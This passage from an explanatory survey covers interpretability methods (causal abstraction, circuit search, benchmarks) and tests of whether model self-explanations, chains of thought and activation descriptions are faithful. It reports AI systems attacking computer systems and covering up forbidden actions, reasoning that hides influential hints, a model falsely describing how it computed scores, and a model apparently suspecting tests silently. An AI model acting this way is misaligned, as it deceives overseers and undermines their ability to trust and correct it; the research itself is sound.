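| $a + b$ | $4 + 6 + 3 = 13$ |
| $a + c$ | $4 + 2 + 9 = 15$ |
| $b + c$ | $1 + 6 + 9 = 16$ |
| $a + b + c$ | $4 + 6 + 9 = 19$ |
| Nothing the network uses | $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses of this kind for the language model GPT-2 small, trained here to add three numbers. The hypotheses differ in whether a given layer has so far added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

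#### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If there are $n$ possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{x,\, x'} \mathbb{1}\bigl[N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)\bigr].$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on $x$ when location $L$ is set to the state it would have on $x'$. Similarly, $A_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output on $x$ when its variable $V$ ($a + b$ in this example) is set to the value it would have on $x'$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The adder has 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs. Larger models have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers use a random sample.

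An IIA score has to be compared with the score of a location the model doesn't use. If the adder ignores $L$, changing $L$ never changes the output, which matches the explanation's prediction only when $a + b$ is the same in both inputs, as it is for 6.7 per cent of pairs. For a variable with only two values, an unused location scores at least 50 per cent, so an IIA of 50 per cent may be no evidence for the explanation.

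#### The general definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the theory behind the test. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, and a translation $\tau$ turns the state of each group into a value of its variable. Neurons outside these groups are left out of the explanation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\bigl(\text{network after intervention } i\bigr) = \text{algorithm after the translated intervention } \omega(i)$$

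for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. We can change the network and then translate the result, or translate the change and then run the algorithm, and the answers must agree. IIA measures how nearly this holds for the final output.

Interchange interventions provide stronger evidence than probes. A probe might read $a + b$ from a location that the network never uses, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues show with a small network built for the purpose. An interchange intervention at that location would leave the output unchanged.

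They also applied the method to language models that had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They had used a tree-shaped logical algorithm to label the sentence pairs. A model based on BERT was right 88 per cent of the time and partly followed the algorithm, while an older type of network was right 46 per cent of the time and showed no sign of doing so.

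A variable may be spread over many neurons that also represent other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the network's internal state that gives the variable its own coordinates. It swaps only those coordinates, then rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts, and researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

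### Small networks with thousands of perfect explanations

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or of two inputs perfectly.

They first looked for circuits that gave the right answer on every validation input when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values always agreed with the neurons' activity. Finally, they started instead from two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 1.

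| Part of the explanation | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuits with their interpretations, in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithms | Both of the two tested |
| Locations for these two algorithms | 159 |

None of the four searches gave a unique answer. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable from these tests.

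Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on different logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm in one location, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits.

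Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Training for longer made little difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the search could cover only the last few layers, where it found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

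#### How different are the explanations?

Some of these explanations differ only in name. For another exclusive-or network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One neuron in the first layer signals "not both inputs are on" and another signals "neither input is on". In one interpretation, a neuron in the next layer computes "the first signal or the second". In another, it copies the first signal. Both interpretations always give the same output, because the first signal is on whenever the second is.

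In the same network, four of 56 formulas for exclusive-or passed the IIA test. Two of the four can use the same neurons with "true" and "false" swapped.

Other differences between explanations are real. The neuron in the second layer has its lowest activity when both inputs are on, a middle value when both are off, and its highest when exactly one is on. If we count activity above 0.777 as "true", the neuron represents "not both". If we raise the threshold to 0.987, it represents "exactly one", which is already the final answer. The two explanations therefore differ on which layer finishes the computation.

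The tests were also fairly easy to pass. The circuits only had to be faithful, so {A} and {B} in the earlier example would both count as perfect circuits, though neither is complete. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so the IIA formula has 16 input pairs for each variable, compared with a million for the adder. Méloux and colleagues accept that small networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

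### When the alignment map does the computing

The rotation in DAS is one way to translate between a network and an algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

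- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.

The adder shows why this is possible. Suppose the network never computes $a + b$ as a separate step. A sufficiently complicated map can still recover the three inputs from the internal state, then write $a + b$ in one group of coordinates and everything else in another. After a swap from $(4, 6, 9)$ into $(1, 2, 3)$, the first group contains 10 and the second contains 3. The reverse map adds these and selects an internal state from which the network will output 13, so the swap succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, computed $a + b$.

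Sutter and colleagues confirmed that such maps can be learned. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and output whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or both differed. With linear maps such as rotations, IIA was high in the early layers and much lower in the third, which suggests that the network represents the individual comparisons early on. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the comparisons appeared to be represented depended on the kind of map used.

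Another test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with language models too small to have learned the task, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent with untrained models.

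The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, IIA was low. Testing on new names is a useful check because the proposed algorithm should work for any name. For a third algorithm in the object-comparison task, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent even with non-linear maps, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

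Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem but misses any variable that a network represents non-linearly, and there is evidence that some networks do this. Sutter and colleagues describe this trade-off as a dilemma. As a language model learned the name task, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which makes the linear result more believable. But they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they recommend deciding case by case.

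### Can several explanations be right?

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If someone only wants to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough.

The comparison holds only when the competing explanations imply the same result for everything the user might do. The two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, but the circuits {A} and {B} imply different results if a developer deletes A, and the developer can run that experiment.

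*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. A network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination. More targeted interventions can help in this case, such as disabling one mechanism to see whether another takes over. If many explanations fit only because there is too little evidence, as often happens with probes, the paper suggests restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting their complexity.

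One obvious way to narrow the candidates is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this can still leave more than one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. IIA doesn't require this.

#### Different circuits, one mechanism

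Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia language models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data and searched for a circuit three times for each model in each of five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism. Comparing circuit diagrams alone could have suggested otherwise, because the circuits for rare tokens were larger and the two sets contained different connections. But connections found only for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most ranges shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common tokens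 also worked.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after another. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

Repeated searches under identical conditions also gave different circuits, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most searches. This makes claims about where the mechanism is more reliable, but it doesn't show which algorithm those connections carry out. The study did not look for differences between word positions or within individual parts, and it could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

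### Networks with a known algorithm

A tool called Tracr builds networks with a known algorithm. It converts programs written in RASP, a simple programming language, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. These weights differ from those of trained networks, so an explanation method that works on Tracr's networks may fail on trained ones.

Alternatively, researchers can train a network to implement a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by swapping the network's internal states during training (interchange interventions) and adjusting the network until these swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, uses a stricter version of this method to produce networks with a known circuit and more natural weights.

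*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used networks of this kind to test a measure of whether two networks run the same algorithm. The measure doesn't require a description of the algorithm. It involves making variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then comparing the network's internal states with those of its variants and of the other network. If a network is usually more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably run different algorithms, and the score is close to 0. If its variants are no more similar to it than the other network is, the score is close to 1.

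Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They converted the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged only 0.01. The measure therefore also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

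They compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this comparison is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

But to make the variants of these language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside the circuit, so an incomplete circuit could distort the score. The measure also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It does help with explanations that differ only in name, because Sun and Toneva count two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two descriptions that differ only in swapping "true" and "false" are therefore equivalent.

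If a search of a model built to run a known algorithm returns a circuit other than the one the builders put in, the search may have failed, or it may have found a second circuit that also works. The builders know that their own explanation is right, but they would need further tests to show that it is the only correct one.

### What benchmarks reward

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a benchmark with four tasks and five models that compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables. To test a circuit-finding method, the benchmark uses the method's ranking of the network's parts or connections to build circuits of increasing size. It then measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, much like an insertion curve for input features. The best circuit-finding methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or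 trained a mask to decide which connections to keep.

To locate a variable, a method identifies a place in the model and a way to separate the variable from everything else there. An interchange intervention then tests whether both are right. DAS, which uses the proposed algorithm during training, did best. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many simpler components without being given an algorithm, did no better than using individual neurons. Mueller and colleagues take these clear differences as a sign of real progress in the field.

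A later competition on the same benchmark improved results for both circuits and variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and ignoring parts with unstable effects both helped with circuits, and that non-linear methods brought substantial gains for variables. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a reason to interpret those gains cautiously. A non-linear method may score higher because it finds variables that rotations miss, or because it does some of the computing itself. Researchers could test which explanation is right by applying the same method to untrained models and to inputs with new names.

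The circuit score has a different gap. It rewards faithfulness, so a method could do well by finding {A} and missing B.

### Where practice stands

Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks in this way. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's long-term aim had been to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

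Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while other approaches, such as translating internal activity into text, are progressing faster. Lindsey also describes new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers want to know why.

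These narrower aims make some of the problems easier. A monitor that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity can be useful without a full account of the algorithm, and developers can measure its accuracy on cases where they know whether the model was being deceptive. Investigating why a model attacked a computer system is harder. The evidence may fit two explanations equally well, for example that the attack was caused by an instruction in the prompt or by something the model learned in training. These causes need different repairs, so the investigators need an experiment to tell them apart, such as running the model again without the instruction.

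## Checking explanations written in words

Investigators who want to know why a model attacked a computer system can also ask the model. When a language model explains its own answer on request, researchers call this a self-explanation. Investigators can also read the chain of thought the model wrote before it acted, or use a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English. Any of these texts can be false even when it is fluent.

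Each kind of text would have to match something different to be correct. "I predicted heart disease because of the chest pain" is a claim about how the model's answer depends on its input, so it is correct if the chest pain made the difference that the sentence implies. People read a chain of thought as the process that led to the answer, so the answer should at least depend on the steps in it. Text translated from internal activity should match what that activity represents. If the text also includes a claim about how the model uses that information, that claim has to be true too.

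### Predicting answers to altered questions

A correct explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers to similar cases from the same datasets, which differed from the originals in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

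If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the score is

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

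These averages include some bad failures. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

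A high score also doesn't show that a model has described its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the other families lost even less. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowledge that only the model has of itself, though they take the drop as evidence that models have some such knowledge. A true explanation can also score zero. If the predictors already assume that chest pain suggests heart disease, an explanation that confirms this won't improve their predictions.

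Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign that a model has privileged knowledge of itself when compared with another model given the same evidence. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model learned from records of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, from records of the other's. Each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

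Their main project was to find the causes of surprising behaviour in ordinary use. An AI agent looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it only once in 30 attempts.

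Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of this kind for their own behaviour. On new cases, reading them helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor.

### Planted hints

Researchers can also add a hint to an exam question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and check whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and have another language model judge whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used cues added to prompts to show that a chain of thought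 can leave out what influenced the answer.

The following counts are invented. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Reasoning credits the hint | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another option | Hinted option | 120 | 80 |
| Another option | Another option | 0 | 550 |
| Hinted option | Hinted option | 100 | 150 |

Only the 200 switches in the first row count, so the model's score is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent.

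Some of those switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the researchers ask the first 750 questions again without the hint, and the model picks the hinted option in 40 of them. The hint then probably caused only about 160 of the 200 switches. If all 40 accidental switches are among the 80 without a mention, the true score is 120 out of 160, or 75 per cent. If they are all among the 120 with a mention, it is 80 out of 160, or 50 per cent.

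The test also doesn't lower the score for false credit. In the third row, the model's explanations credit the professor for 100 answers that the model also gave without the hint. A model whose explanations credited the hint every time would therefore score 100 per cent.

The result also depends on what the judge counts as a mention. A model might write "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then argue for B. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7 per cent of the chains of thought as faithful, while pattern matching combined with another language model gave 82.6 per cent. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. By a rough keyword count, models also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the final answers that users see.

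Even a perfect hint test would cover only one factor, and the rest of the explanation could be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models change their answers in response to hints less often. If a model switched its answer in only five of the 1,000 questions, its score would be based on only those five cases, and researchers would learn almost nothing about its other explanations.

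### Whether the cited reasons have an effect

Researchers can also change concepts already in the question, instead of planting a cause, and compare the effects on the model's answer with the reasons in its explanation. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient in 80 of 100 runs. The count falls to 30 when researchers change the type of chest pain, but only to 78 when they change the patient's age. An explanation that cites age and leaves out chest pain would be badly wrong.

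Matton and colleagues tested explanations this way in 2025 and found that models were less faithful on ethical questions. Mayne and colleagues got a similar result with their own measure: the gain was 6 per cent on moral dilemmas and 43 per cent on diabetes. But they object to changing one concept at a time because it can miss interactions between concepts and produce impossible cases. When they tried it on breast cancer records, some of the altered records made no medical sense.

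In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested numerical self-explanations on ten datasets. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1-8B had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops. The models scored how much each field or word had mattered to their answer, and also proposed changes to the records that would reverse it.

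To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of the records first and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve, where lower is better. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.13 to 0.32, while specialised methods based on altering the records many times and checking the output stayed below 0.1. When the models proposed changes to whole fields, 63 to 81 per cent of them reversed the answer, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for the specialised methods.

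The comparison somewhat favours the specialised methods. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record until the model's answer changes, so its perfect result for proposed changes follows from how it works. The removal test also measures accuracy rather than whether the output changed. If a misleading field caused a wrong answer, removing it could raise accuracy, which would make a correct explanation look worse.

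Other results don't depend on these measures. For Claude and LLaMA, rewording the request often changed the ranking of the fields considerably, and correlations between rankings were mostly from 0 to 0.5. When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually reported having run LIME, but in several conversations it described the numbers as placeholders.

Self-explanations can still be useful as guesses to test. Teofili and colleagues used the fields that the models named to narrow the search of the specialised methods. This gave results nearly as good as a full search with much less computation.

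Researchers can check a proposed change by making it and seeing whether the answer reverses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models usually propose changes that reverse the answer but are much larger than necessary. When researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models typically proposed one too small to change the answer. Randl et al. (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, solve this second problem by generating many proposals and keeping those that work. For those proposals, the claim "this change would have reversed the answer" is true even if the model was only guessing.

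### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it and letting the model continue from there, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Suppose a model writes "17 boxes of 3 pens make 51 pens, and 4 more make 55". If we change 51 to 61 and the model then answers 65, its answer depends on that step. If it still answers 55, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake.

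A model that can solve the problem without writing anything down may also give the same answer however we change the written steps. The steps could still correctly describe how it usually solves such problems, but they did not produce this answer.

Even when a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the chain of thought may not contain the whole explanation. A hint can lead the model to write a one-sided argument that then determines the answer. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the chain of thought would pass this test even though it never mentions the hint.

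### When a true reason leaves something out

The four tests can therefore disagree about the same explanation. Suppose an exam question describes a patient who has a fever after returning from the tropics, and includes a hint that a professor suspects malaria. The model answers "malaria" and writes that a fever after a trip to the tropics suggests malaria. Suppose it would have answered "influenza" if either the trip or the hint had been missing.

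| Test | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting altered cases | The patient stayed at home | Pass: readers correctly expect a different answer |
| Planted hint | No hint | Fail: the answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the hint |
| Effect of the cited reason | No trip | Pass: the trip matters, as the explanation implies |
| Edited reasoning | "The tropics" becomes "Norway" | Pass, if the model now answers "influenza" |

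The explanation would also have failed the prediction test if one of the altered cases had omitted the hint, because readers would have wrongly predicted "malaria" again. Mayne and colleagues changed only facts about the case, so we can't tell from their score whether an explanation leaves out something about how the question was asked.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the malaria example, the explanation can omit the professor and still be correct if it claims only that the trip contributed to the answer. It is wrong if it claims that the trip was the only reason, or that the model would have given the same answer without the professor.

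People who ask for reasons usually expect all the important ones, and US rules require credit-denial notices to give them. But no explanation can list everything that affects a model's answer, which might include the language of the question and the order of the options. As with other simplified explanations, the criterion needs a tolerance, which here is the largest effect that an explanation may leave out. A doctor relying on the malaria diagnosis needs to know about the hint, because the model has only repeated someone else's opinion.

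### Text translated from internal activity

A model may not write down what influenced it, so some researchers try to read it from the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model. The first describes the model's activity at one word of the text, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activity.

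Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an internal state without describing it truthfully. For example, if the first copy wrote "Paris" whenever the activity represented Rome, and the second learned to read "Paris" as Rome, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, so the two copies were not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But translation would not reveal a consistent swap of Paris and Rome, because the French description would contain the same swap.

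The descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. For example, when the model Qwen read a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA's description gave several other names, including Kristopher Ellis. Yet the descriptions were also informative. A language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

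When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that, for Claude, the rate of false claims was substantial but roughly constant. They recommend reading the descriptions for general themes, which are more often right than specific details, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several words.

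A claim about a model's activity may be true even if the text the model read doesn't support it. If a model reads "the capital of France" and its activity represents Paris, a description that mentions Paris is correct even though the word never appeared. The tool is meant to find such things. The text is therefore good evidence against claims about what the text contains, such as a wrong name, but not against claims about what the model's activity represents.

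#### Telling a readout from a guess

A correct description may also come from something other than the model's thinking. The tool could recover the input text from the activity and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this problem text inversion. The tool is itself a language model, so it could also answer from its own general knowledge.

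The simplest check is to ask the same questions of a language model that sees the input text but not the activity. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for LIT, a tool that answers questions about another model's activity, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. On the model Llama, LIT and the text-only model both scored 64 per cent. On Ministral, LIT scored 61 per cent and the text-only model 68 per cent. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that LIT reads anything beyond the input.

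Li and colleagues then taught models invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The tools had no prior information about these facts, so they could answer correctly only by extracting them from the models' activity. LIT and an untrained method, Patchscopes, got every question wrong.

When the researchers trained LIT on the facts as well, its average accuracy rose to 24 per cent. But it also averaged 27 per cent on a model that had never learned the facts. A faithful readout of that model should have contained none of them, so LIT's correct answers apparently came from its own training.

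Newer tests of NLAs are more encouraging. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. NLAs built for the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. They can't have copied it from the model's words, but they might have inferred it from the hints. The fair comparison is therefore with a language model that sees only the same hints.

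Wrong answers can also reveal where a tool gets its information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that repeat a word from the question, such as "secret", from ones that repeat a word from the input, such as "password". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so that researchers know what each internal state contains and can check every claim. It also compares reconstructions with activity from unrelated cases to see how close a match to expect by chance.

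#### Changing the activity

A stronger test is to edit the description, change the model's internal activity to match, and see whether its output changes accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model ended the line with the new rhyme.

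This shows that the activity affects the output, but not that the whole description is true. Adding anything related to mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse". In an experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activity influenced the choice but argue it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards.

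They raise the same objection to a finding that matters more for safety. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if Claude's activity represented only that the prompt looked artificial. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using real requests that look artificial and tests that look real.

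#### From what a model represents to why it acts

A true description of a model's activity may not explain its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked it to predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would affect a particular behaviour. Claude could use an NLA, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activity) or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

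The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When a change affected the behaviour, the NLA's text stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. In the code example, a description might mention parameter names and a number range without stating that one led to the other.

The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are easier to find because the training leaves traces of concepts that don't appear in the conversation. They also point out that their test covers only behaviour that anyone could investigate by editing the prompt, while people most need these tools when they can't investigate behaviour that way.

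NLAs may still suggest what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues report that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In either case, the cause was only a hypothesis until Anthropic's researchers found the examples in the training data.
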